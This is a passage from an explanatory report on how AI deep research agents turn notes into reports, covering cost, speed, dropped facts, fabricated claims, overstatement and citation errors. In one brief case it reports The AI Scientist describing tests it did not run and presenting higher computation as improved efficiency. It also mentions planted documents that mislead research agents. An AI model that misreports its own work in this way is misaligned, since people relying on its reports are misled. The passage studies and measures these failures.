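Drafting during research processes less than half as many tokens as writing in order with all the notes, but costs almost the same because it produces eleven full drafts. This supports Prateek's point that a single pass is cheaper than repeated refinement. The table covers only the writing, though, and drafting during research might be worth the money if it improves the search.

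### How caching changes the costs

Much of this reading is repeated, and model providers charge less for repeated input. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it if the next request starts with exactly the same content. By default, Anthropic keeps the stored version for five minutes, and each use restarts that period. For the models on that page, storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading stored tokens with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the normal price.

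To benefit from this, a system that writes sections in order has to put the notes first, then the sections written so far, then the instruction for the next section. That way, only the newest section and the instruction are new at each step. If Fable 5.2 has the same 1.25 multiplier for storing, writing in order with all the notes costs about $2.34 instead of $16.94, only 76 cents more than a single pass.

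Selecting notes then saves much less. The selected notes change from section to section, so they have to come after the earlier sections in the prompt, and the provider charges full price for them. The cost is about $1.88, 46 cents less than with all the notes. At these prices, a developer can decide how many notes to show the model mainly by what produces the better report.

The savings depend on the provider. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens with GPT-6 Astra, so writing sections in order with all the notes costs about $4.34, compared with $1.97 for a single pass. But OpenAI also doubles the input price and raises the output price by half when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so a single pass can cost more for very large collections of notes. With 300,000 tokens of notes, a single pass would cost $7.95, while writing sections in parallel from selected notes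 would avoid the surcharge and cost $4.30.

Parallel agents that all read the full notes can easily miss the cache. The cached notes become available only once the model begins its first response, so if 25 agents start together, the provider processes the notes 25 times. Anthropic recommends waiting for the first response to begin before sending the other requests. With Fable 5.2, this would reduce the cost from $14.44 to about $2.03.

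Caching saves little money in procedures that rewrite the whole report, because it doesn't make output cheaper. In the example with ten rounds of drafting, output accounts for $11.44 of the $16.47.

### How long does the writing take?

Writing the sections in parallel is much faster than writing the whole report in a single pass. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a single pass takes a little over eight minutes for a 26,000-token report. Writing the sections one after another takes at least as long, since the model writes the same number of tokens and also processes a new prompt for each section.

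If 25 agents write sections at the same time, an average section takes about 20 seconds. The user has to wait for the longest section, but even one of 3,000 tokens takes less than a minute. A faster model narrows the gap, but Opus 5 in its fast mode, which runs at about 2.5 times its standard speed, would still take a little over three minutes to finish the single pass.

One full revision doubles the writing time to about 16 minutes. If a system drafts in ten rounds during research and rewrites the full report each time, the writing alone would take about 90 minutes. Such a system would probably need shorter drafts or fewer rounds to be practical for a user waiting for an answer.

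In LangChain's third version, agents still research in parallel, so writing the report in one pass adds only the minutes that parallel writing would have saved. A user who has already waited for the research may accept a few more minutes for a report whose sections fit together.

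## Which facts are dropped, and which claims are added, between notes and report?

The agent takes notes from web pages, condenses the notes into findings, and writes the report from the findings. Each step shortens the text and can leave out a fact that the report should include.

Suppose the pages an agent finds about the ten insurers contain 100 facts that a good report should include, and each step keeps 80% of those that reach it. The notes then contain 80 of them, the findings 64 and the report 51 (100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so almost half are lost even though each step drops only a fifth.

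The writing procedure affects only the last step. A writer that used every finding would raise the total from 51 to 64. So would writing directly from the notes without condensing them first. Neither change would recover the 20 facts that never got into the notes, and someone who sees only the finished report can't tell which step to fix.

### How much disappears, and at which step?

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared what agents retrieved with what they reported. Their benchmark arranges facts from Wikipedia in a tree, with the subject of the question at the root. For a question about roguelikes, a genre of video games, a fact one link from the root is that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name. A fact two links away is that *Rogue* inspired another game, *Hack*, and a fact three links away is that *Hack* later ran on other platforms, sometimes with graphics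 instead of text characters. The agent sees only the question, while a model judge looks for about 300 of these facts per question.

Seven models researched 24 questions in the same copy of Wikipedia, and a judge checked which facts were covered in the material each model retrieved and then in its report. The reports did not fully cover 47% of the facts that the retrieved material had fully covered. Qwen3.8 Max kept the largest share (66%) and Qwen3.7 Plus the smallest (36%). A fact's distance from the subject mattered more than the model. Depending on the model, the reports kept 66% to 90% of the facts one link from the subject, but only 16% to 46% of the facts three links away.

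Leaving out a fact isn't always a mistake. A report of 1,500 words can't hold 300 facts, and the judge counted a fact as lost even if the report still covered part of it. But a qualification can also be dropped because it relates only indirectly to the subject. In the report about free buses, the roadworks help explain the traffic figure, not the buses, so the report can easily leave them out.

The same data show why it helps to separate facts the agent never found from facts the writer left out. The benchmark's breadth score measures how well a text covers the main directions of a topic. By this measure, Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved slightly more than Qwen3.8 Max (52.9 against 49.4), but its reports covered much less (33.8 against 44.4). A developer who looked only at the reports might make Qwen3.7 Plus search more, even though it had already found the missing material.

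The share of losses that occur in writing rather than search depends on the task. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), agents investigate computer intrusions and cite the log records that prove each action by the attacker. With fewer records available, their reports lost the support for some actions. When eleven models had only endpoint records, 72.7% of these losses occurred because their queries never returned complete evidence. In the other 27.3%, the agents had the evidence but didn't cite it. When the restriction was tiered retention of records instead, uncited evidence accounted for 55.6% of the losses.

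*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) found that most failures occurred when models had to pick the critical evidence out of a large pool or combine it into well-supported intermediate claims. Fewer occurred when models produced the final answer from evidence that was already in order. A model that writes in a single pass from raw notes has to do all of this in one generation, while a system with good condensed findings has done much of it before it starts writing.

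### What never reaches the notes

Agents often cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested two models with web search on 65 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 90 words. A snippet may contain a study's main result, but the limits of that result are often further down the page.

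A note can also overstate a claim because the part of the source it comes from does. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) uses a language model's ratings to compare how confidently papers state their main claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious of the three. A note that accurately copies the abstract of such a paper therefore states the claim more confidently than the paper's discussion does.

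A report also leaves out facts from sources that the agent never found. As *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out, a report can faithfully summarize everything the agent read and still reach a different conclusion from the one the available evidence supports. The cause may be the search queries, the choice of documents or a decision to stop early, and the report doesn't reveal which. A writing procedure can correct this only if it sends the agent back to search.

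### Why does a writer ignore notes it has?

Models drop facts partly because they use long inputs unevenly. In early tests, they made better use of information at the beginning and end of a long input than in the middle, a pattern researchers have called "lost in the middle" since 2023. The models tested are now outdated, but the problem hasn't gone away.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which models had to answer a question placed at different points in a long stretch of filler. When the filler was other questions without solutions, all five models in the first round did much worse with the target question in the middle. Their accuracy fell by 22 to 94 percentage points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Four newer releases, tested later, all still showed drops with this filler. When the filler included solutions, three of the four stayed within six points of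 their accuracy with the question at the end, even at 64,000 tokens.

So a model can pass one long-input test and fail another of the same length. Notes for a report are like the difficult filler in that both contain many short entries in a similar format. But a report writer has to draw on dozens of notes rather than answer one question among many, so we can't estimate how many notes a writer will miss from the size of these drops.

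*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the pattern is built into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to its mathematical analysis, an untrained transformer already gives the middle of its input less influence than the two ends. In an experiment, the gap grew during the first 100 steps of training. The paper leaves open whether special training could close the gap. The newer models' results with one kind of filler suggest that training can at least reduce it.

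Whether a fact reaches the report also seems to depend on when and how often the agent found it. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed six agents through their whole research process. They grouped the retrieved passages by content, ranked the groups by relevance and checked which ones the agents used to support a claim. The agents used far fewer passages from later stages, although the average relevance of the retrieved documents tended to rise. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that agents stop attending to new information once early findings fill their context. The agents' neglect of relevant material also tended to increase, although they may have used fewer later passages partly because later searches fill smaller gaps.

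The agents also favored information that appeared often. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and all six agents ignored a larger share of the small ones. Part of this difference may arise because a group counted as used if the agent used any passage from it, which gave large groups more chances. If the preference is real, agents are more likely to leave out qualifications, which may appear in only one source. For example, ten news articles might repeat that traffic fell after the buses became free, while only the road agency mentions the roadworks.

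Limited output space is another reason reports drop facts. Huang, Yan and colleagues repeated the research on 24 questions with a target length of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half, from 2,252 words to 1,198, but their overall coverage score fell by only about 12%, from 49.1% to 43.3%. They still scored five points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports of nearly the same length, so coverage depends on which facts a model chooses as well as how much space it has. The results for other models were less regular. Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, wrote a third more than before and covered slightly less. Every agent searched again, so some of these changes may come from the new searches.

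A single pass can produce a long report that covers many facts. LangChain's Open Deep Research, which writes its report in one pass, averaged 7,130 words and 57.1% overall coverage with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the benchmark's own research framework, the same model wrote 1,437 words and reached 45.4%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research got 52.2% on the same questions. LangChain's system also ran about 134 searches per question instead of 10, so its advantage may have nothing to do with the writing.

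### Where do the added claims come from?

If the outline includes a section that the notes barely cover, a model can fill the gap with claims from its training. The prompt may encourage this, for instance by setting a minimum length. Zhao and colleagues generated reports with a prompt that requires at least 3,000 words, at least four sentences in every paragraph and explicit transitions between sections. It also calls for the model to use its own expertise as well as the documents, though it forbids invented facts.

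Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured where such claims enter. In three open-source systems, they compared sentences from each agent with the text that agent had received, so if a searcher invents a figure and the writer copies it, the error counts only against the searcher. The errors include unsupported content, which they call hallucination, and missing or incomplete citations.

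| Agent | Sentences with a mistake | Share of mistakes that are unsupported content |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-Q, note-taker | 70.8% | 79% |
| AI-Q, final writer | 30.9% | 31% |
| MS-Agent, note-taker | 46.6% | 92% |
| MS-Agent, chapter writer | 61.6% | 78% |
| MS-Agent, final assembler | 16.8% | 0% |

Multiplying the two columns gives unsupported content in about 56% of the sentences by AI-Q's note-taker and 10% of those by its final writer. These rates are high partly because a sentence failed if the input supported only part of it. The judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

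The agents made far fewer mistakes when they summarized one document at a time. Only 0.9% of the sentences in MS-Agent's single-document summaries contained a mistake, compared with 62% of the sentences from AI-Q's searcher, which summarizes all the results of a query together. A model that combines sources also has to supply the links between them, and these can be wrong even if every fact is right.

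AI-Q and MS-Agent give their final writers stronger models, so the table doesn't show that the role itself makes final writers more careful than note-takers. The third system, TrajectoryKit, uses the same small model at every stage, and most of its mistakes at each stage were unsupported content. Its final writer often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. MS-Agent's chapter writer runs on a smaller model than its final assembler, so that system's results aren't good evidence against writing in chapters.

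Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the finished reports back to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors started with the final writer and 14.8% with the note-taker, even though the note-taker makes mistakes much more often. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing works backward from the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a note contains a false figure and the final writer then drops its citation, the tracing counts only the final writer's mistake. The share of errors that start in the notes could therefore be larger than 14.8%.

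In another test, AI-Q's writer received short extracts from the sources instead of the condensed notes. The share of statements supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the RACE score hardly changed. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the gain is uncertain, but we would expect a gain from removing a step that often adds errors.

### Errors that the writer inherits

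A writer that follows its notes closely will repeat their errors. Hirsch and colleagues found cases in which a searcher made up a claim and both later agents passed it on faithfully. The source can also be wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests the effect of such sources by planting documents that argue for a false conclusion in the style of an academic paper, a technical blog or a forum post. Singha Roy and colleagues, summarizing research on such attacks, write that a single misleading document can lead to a false conclusion in the final report.

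Plans can cause similar errors. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist. The system had planned to test a method with several settings. After changes to its code, it effectively tested only one, but its paper still described the full set. In another case, the aim was to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computation, and the paper presented this as "improved training efficiency".

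Rasheed and colleagues add that a reviewing agent often has the same evidence as the writer, so it can't detect that a note misreports its source unless it opens the source.

Zhan and colleagues classify all these problems by where they arise. The initials of their four categories spell PING:

- **Propagation:** the agent plans a later step on the basis of an earlier false claim.
- **Intent:** the agent misunderstands the request or ignores part of it.
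- **Noise-induced:** the agent has retrieved relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that no retrieved source supports (fabrication), or cites a source that doesn't support it (misattribution).

They tested the six agents on 100 questions. The table's two grounding columns give shares of all claims, including those in intermediate summaries. The score for unused evidence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent systematically ignored the most valuable material.

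| Agent | Fabrication | Misattribution | Unused evidence | Parts of the request ignored | Steps based on earlier errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | n/a | n/a |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

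Every agent made claims that none of its sources supported, at a rate of 10% to 15%. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions on which two other agents had made many errors, and added 25 that have no answer. An agent that did well in one error category could also do badly in another. Salesforce's agent left the least evidence unused, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it ignored more of the request than any other agent.

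The low propagation figures in the last column count only planned steps. Zhan and colleagues also linked false claims to later claims that follow from them. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the first third of the research. Salesforce's agent had fewer early ones, and over 40% of its errors came in the last third. An early error can shape later searches and notes, so several notes may appear to confirm it by the time the writing starts.

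### Do errors collect at the end of a long text?

In a single pass, the model's own text makes up more and more of its context. If the model relies more on that text and less on the notes, the later parts of the report should contain more unsupported claims.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that the source supported the later parts of summaries less well for three of four small models. The models summarized documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to 30% of the original length. The researchers divided each summary into fifths and used another model to score how well the source supported each statement. For Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, didn't show a consistent decline.

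Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, may explain the difference. In most of the models, attention shifted toward their own text as the summary grew, but in Mistral it stayed much more even. This is only a correlation in a few models. The scoring method may also underrate endings, because it compared each statement with one part of the source at a time, so a correct statement that draws on several parts could get a low score. But scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, which suggests that the method doesn't fully explain the difference.

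*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in false claims toward the end of a text. Its position analysis mostly covers short outputs with 12 claims or fewer, whereas a long report can contain hundreds. The summaries by Yang and colleagues were longer, but at most about 2,400 tokens, less than a tenth of the 26,000-token report used to compare costs. Neither result shows whether current models become less faithful toward the end of a full report.

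Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline. When Llama summarized a 7,000-token article in pieces and then merged the summaries, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75. This suggests that generating less text at a time can help a small model stay close to its source. Writing a report section by section also keeps each generation short, but if the model rereads all the earlier sections, its own text still fills much of the context.

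### Conclusions that are stronger than the evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "smoothing" for when a model turns sources that partly disagree, or apply only under certain conditions, into one confident statement. A claim counts as smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and some of them support at least part of it, but the evidence as a whole doesn't justify its strength or scope.

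Their method, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually six or seven, with any qualifications the report gives.
2. For each conclusion, a support agent searches the full text of all the cited documents for evidence in its favor. A skeptic agent searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as the size of an effect or the conditions under which it holds.
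4. It sorts the evidence from both agents by aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side.
5. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no smoothing, 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially overstated, and 4 or more means that the overstatement is severe. A 5 is fundamentally misleading and may have no support at all.

If the claim is that free buses reduced car traffic, the support agent would find the 4% fall in traffic, and the skeptic agent would find the roadworks and the survey in which only 12% of new riders had driven before. A judge that sees all three findings has good reason to give the claim a lower score.

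The researchers tested seven systems on questions from ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. The first four systems in the table are general models with web search, and DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the four datasets.

| System | Mean score | Materially overstated (3–5) | Severely overstated (4–5) |
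|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 23–35% |

In every case, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially overstated, and for Gemini Deep Research the share was 85% to 93%. Complete inventions were rare in most systems. Typically, a conclusion had some support but claimed more than that support justified.

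The reports went beyond their sources in three main ways. Some combined findings that no source had tested together. One of these stated that three techniques for making a model more efficient would keep even very large models fast, although the sources had examined each technique only in particular settings. Others extended a result beyond the conditions in which it held. Still others treated an unsolved problem as solved, such as a report that said a method "fundamentally resolves" a difficulty that it only reduces. The user's question can also contribute, because a model asked which of two approaches is more promising may pick one and drop the qualifications that make the choice less clear.

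The exact percentages depend on how strictly the judge scores. Two people independently scored 73 of the conclusions. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and one of them matched the judge's score 56% of the time. Most disagreements were by a single point. But that person gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or higher. The large gap between Gemini and Luna is therefore more reliable than the exact share of misleading conclusions for either system.

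The seven systems differ in their models, searches and instructions, so we can't tell from the ranking whether single-pass writing causes overstatement. Report length provides some indirect evidence. Gemini wrote the longest reports, but within each system, longer reports scored only slightly higher. The correlation was 0.12 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and it wasn't statistically significant in any single system. If generating long text were the main cause of overstatement, we would expect a stronger correlation. However, the reports answered different questions, and some topics may be easier to overstate than others.

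In a further experiment on 61 questions, Luna and Sonnet 5 wrote new reports with web search turned off. Their context included the full text of the documents they had originally cited. In some runs, they also got instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence.

| Condition | Materially overstated, Luna | Materially overstated, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
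| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the documents and instructions removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. The reports became 30% to 40% longer, so the reduction didn't come from writing less. An instruction to mention limitations works better if the writer has the passages in which the sources describe them. Better source material and a different prompt may therefore reduce overstatement in a single-pass system without additional generations.

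## Why do citations in a finished report go wrong?

A citation should let a reader check a claim without repeating the research. It can fail in four ways. Suppose the report about free buses says that car traffic in the centre fell 4%:

| Fault | Example | Does a check of the address reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work doesn't exist | The report cites a study of free buses that nobody wrote | Often, but an invented title can carry the working address of another work |
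| The address doesn't open | The road agency has moved its traffic figures to another page | Yes |
| The source doesn't support the claim | The report cites the passenger survey, which has no traffic figures | No, someone has to read the survey |
| The claim has no source | The report gives the figure without a citation | No, there is no address to check |

Checking whether a link opens isn't enough to tell whether the cited work exists. Pages for real works often disappear, and a working link may lead to a different work. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a published conference paper that cites a nonexistent article on AI for language learning, with a link that opens a real paper on a different subject. A program that only tests whether the page opens would accept this reference, but one that also compares the titles would not.

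To find a claim without a source, someone has to read the report itself and decide which statements need one. Groundedness includes such claims in its measurement, but citation accuracy doesn't.

### How do citations get into the text?

The simplest way to add citations is to let the model write each reference or web address token by token, like the rest of the text. Every character of an address has to be right, but training to predict the next token favors plausible text over accurate text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a fundamental cause of invented content. If the address of the road agency's 2022 report ends in "traffic-2022", the model may write "traffic-2023" and so cite a report that the agency never published.

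Models seem to invent references mainly because they are asked for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. When the prompt didn't ask for sources, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Keeping only references cited by at least three models raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, so different models rarely invent the same work. A prompt that requires a citation after every sentence may therefore lead a model to invent references wherever the notes contain no source.

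A safer method is to have the model copy short identifiers instead of writing addresses. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, describes how this can work in academic search tools:

1. The system gives every stored passage an identifier and sends the model both the passage and the identifier.
2. The model writes a statement and puts the identifier after it.
3. An ordinary program replaces the identifier with the full reference. If the identifier doesn't match any retrieved passage, the program flags it.

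With this method, the model can't cite an invented source unnoticed, but it can still copy the wrong identifier. If it writes "traffic fell 4%" and adds the identifier of note 2, the citation points to the passenger survey. The program also repeats any errors in the stored references, such as a wrong publication year. If a note misrepresents its source, even the right identifier leads to a source that doesn't support the claim.

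The third method adds citations after the writing, as a separate agent does in Anthropic's 2025 research system. This agent starts from a claim and looks for a source that fits. If the report says that traffic fell 4% "as a result" of the free buses, the agent will find the 4% in the road agency's figures and may cite them, although the agency gave no cause for the fall.

A model that cites while it writes may also take a claim from its training and then attach a document that seems to match. The document may happen to support the claim, even though the claim didn't come from it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites research that put the share of such citations at up to 57% for systems with retrieval.

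The timing of citations may matter less than the retrieval of sources. In another comparison that Rao and colleagues cite, human evaluators found a hallucination rate of 41% when models cited while writing and 37% when they added citations afterwards. Retrieval had the largest effect on quality in both cases. With either method, a later revision can also lose citations or separate them from their claims.

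### How many addresses are invented?

Rao and colleagues tested web addresses cited in answers to two sets of questions. The first set was the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, for which answers already existed. In those answers, ten systems, two deep research agents and eight models listed as search-augmented, had cited 23,269 addresses. A program tried to open each one. If an address failed, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues counted a failed address as a real page that had gone offline if it had a saved copy, and as invented if it did not. The table shows five of the ten systems.

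| System | Addresses | Didn't open | No saved copy ("invented") | Saved copy (offline) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI, deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

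Across all ten, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% had no saved copy. Google's agent cited an average of 113 addresses per task, about 15 of which may never have existed. OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41, and only one or two of those may never have existed.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models that run a single search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented them less often than the average search model. Comparing Google's products is more informative because they use the same model, whose rate was 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Something in the longer process therefore probably adds errors. Rao and colleagues suspect that the model blends parts of the addresses it has retrieved, but they couldn't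 see inside the system.

None of the failed addresses from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models belonged to pages that had gone offline. We would expect a few such pages if the addresses came from real searches, because search engines sometimes return pages that have since gone offline. Their absence suggests the models wrote at least some addresses from memory, though each model's sample had only about 300 to 400 addresses.

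A real page that went offline before the archive saved it counts as invented, which makes the rates too high. Rao and colleagues nevertheless consider the rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The second set contained 168,021 addresses from three models that answered 2,177 expert questions. Of these, 8.2% didn't open, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. Many of the failures may therefore be dead links that came from the search results and not from the model.

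### Can a program correct the addresses?

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that reports whether an address works and whether the archive has a copy. The models answered 435 of the expert questions and could test and replace their citations over several rounds. The share of addresses that didn't open fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
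| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. When the researchers opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 11% were dead. That would add one or two percentage points to the figures after correction.

The method also needs a model that acts on the results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in the model's final answers still didn't work.

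The experiment measured only whether the addresses worked. A model that replaces a dead address with a live one may pick a page that doesn't support the claim, which is harder to find than a dead address.

### How often do real sources fail to support the claim?

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited public search engines and deep research agents as they stood in August 2025. The audit used 303 questions, 168 about debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. Each answer was turned into two tables, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The first table recorded which sources each statement cited, and the second recorded which sources supported it, as judged by a model.

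Comparing a table of the sources each statement cites with a table of the sources that support it can separate wrong citations from missing sources. In one worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Of the six statements relevant to the question, five are supported by at least one listed source and one is supported by none. Some of the wrong citations were therefore made when a correct source was on the list.

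| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations per statement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 1.4 |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 0.3 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 0.2 |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 0.2 |
| YouChat, ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% | 1.7 |
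| GPT-5 with search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 0.4 |

GPT-5's deep research mode did best by a wide margin, but it also wrote by far the longest answers. Each answer had about 200 citations, so even at 79% accuracy, around 40 of them don't support their statement. Perplexity's agent had only about six citations per answer, so its 58% accuracy applies to only a small part of the text.

Some systems also listed sources they never cited, which can make a report look better supported than it is. YouChat's deep research mode listed 57 sources on average and never cited two-thirds of them.

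The exact percentages are doubtful. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human annotators' verdicts on 100 checks. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in the text. For three of the seven systems, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%. These shares measure different things, so the table may contain an error.

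Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also left out the roughly 15% of sources that their program couldn't open, which can make citation accuracy look too high. Suppose a report has 100 citations. If 15 lead to pages that don't open and 68 of the other 85 are correct, measured accuracy is 68/85, or 80%, but the reader can confirm only 68 of the 100.

### Can a good report have bad citations?

A report can score well for quality while most of its citations fail. Zhu and colleagues list RACE scores alongside citation accuracy from FACT, the citation check of DeepResearch Bench:

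| System | Model | RACE | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | GPT-5 | 50.60 | 34.74% | 22 |
| OpenAI's agent | n/a | 46.45 | 75.01% | 40 |
| Google's agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.71 | 78.30% | 165 |
| WebWeaver | Qwen3-235B | 50.80 | 75.72% | 153 |
| FS-Researcher | GPT-5 | 52.76 | 60.04% | 113 |
| FS-Researcher | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.51 | 78.20% | 57 |
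| FS-Researcher | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.94 | 76.17% | 140 |

LangChain's system, which writes its report in one pass, scored four points higher than OpenAI's agent on RACE, but its citation accuracy was less than half as high. The RACE score doesn't reflect this because the judge isn't given the citations.

Part of the low figure may come from where the model puts its citations. FS-Researcher was much less accurate with GPT-5 than with the other two models, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5 tends to stack several citations at the end of a paragraph.

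Suppose a paragraph contains four facts, each from a different source. If the model puts each citation directly after its fact, all four pairs of claim and source are correct, and accuracy is 100%. If it puts all four citations after the last sentence, accuracy falls to 25%, although the facts and sources are the same. This happens whether the evaluation assigns all four citations to the last fact or to every fact. In the first case, one of four pairs is correct, and the first three facts appear to have no source. In the second, 4 of 16 pairs are correct.

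The problem affects readers as well as measurement. Someone who wants to check the first fact may have to open all four sources to find the right one.

Stacking probably can't explain the whole result for LangChain's system, since FS-Researcher scored 25 points higher with the same model. But the two systems also search differently and keep different notes. In LangChain's system, the research agents condense their findings before the writer sees them, and a fact may lose its link to the right source then. The low score is therefore a reason not to rely on RACE alone, but it isn't evidence that writing in one pass damages citations.

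Citation accuracy also varies with the test. Google's agent scored 78% on FACT but 50% on DeepTRACE. The tests differed in their questions, dates and methods of checking, so you can only compare systems within the same test, and even then citation style can affect the result.

### What happens when nobody checks?

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how organizations use AI agents. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) says that the firm withdrew it in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were wrong. *Incident 1563* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. The entry also notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or to what extent.

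The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 526-page healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly $1.6 million for it. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how the healthcare report cited papers that don't exist and named real researchers as their authors. Deloitte replied that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report. If so, the invented papers came from the search for references rather than from the writing.

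Invented references have also become more common in research papers. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conference series. A program flagged references whose titles it couldn't find in databases, and the researchers checked the flagged papers by hand. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). These figures are minimums because the search covered only some kinds of references. The manual check was essential because only a tenth of the flagged papers contained an invented reference.

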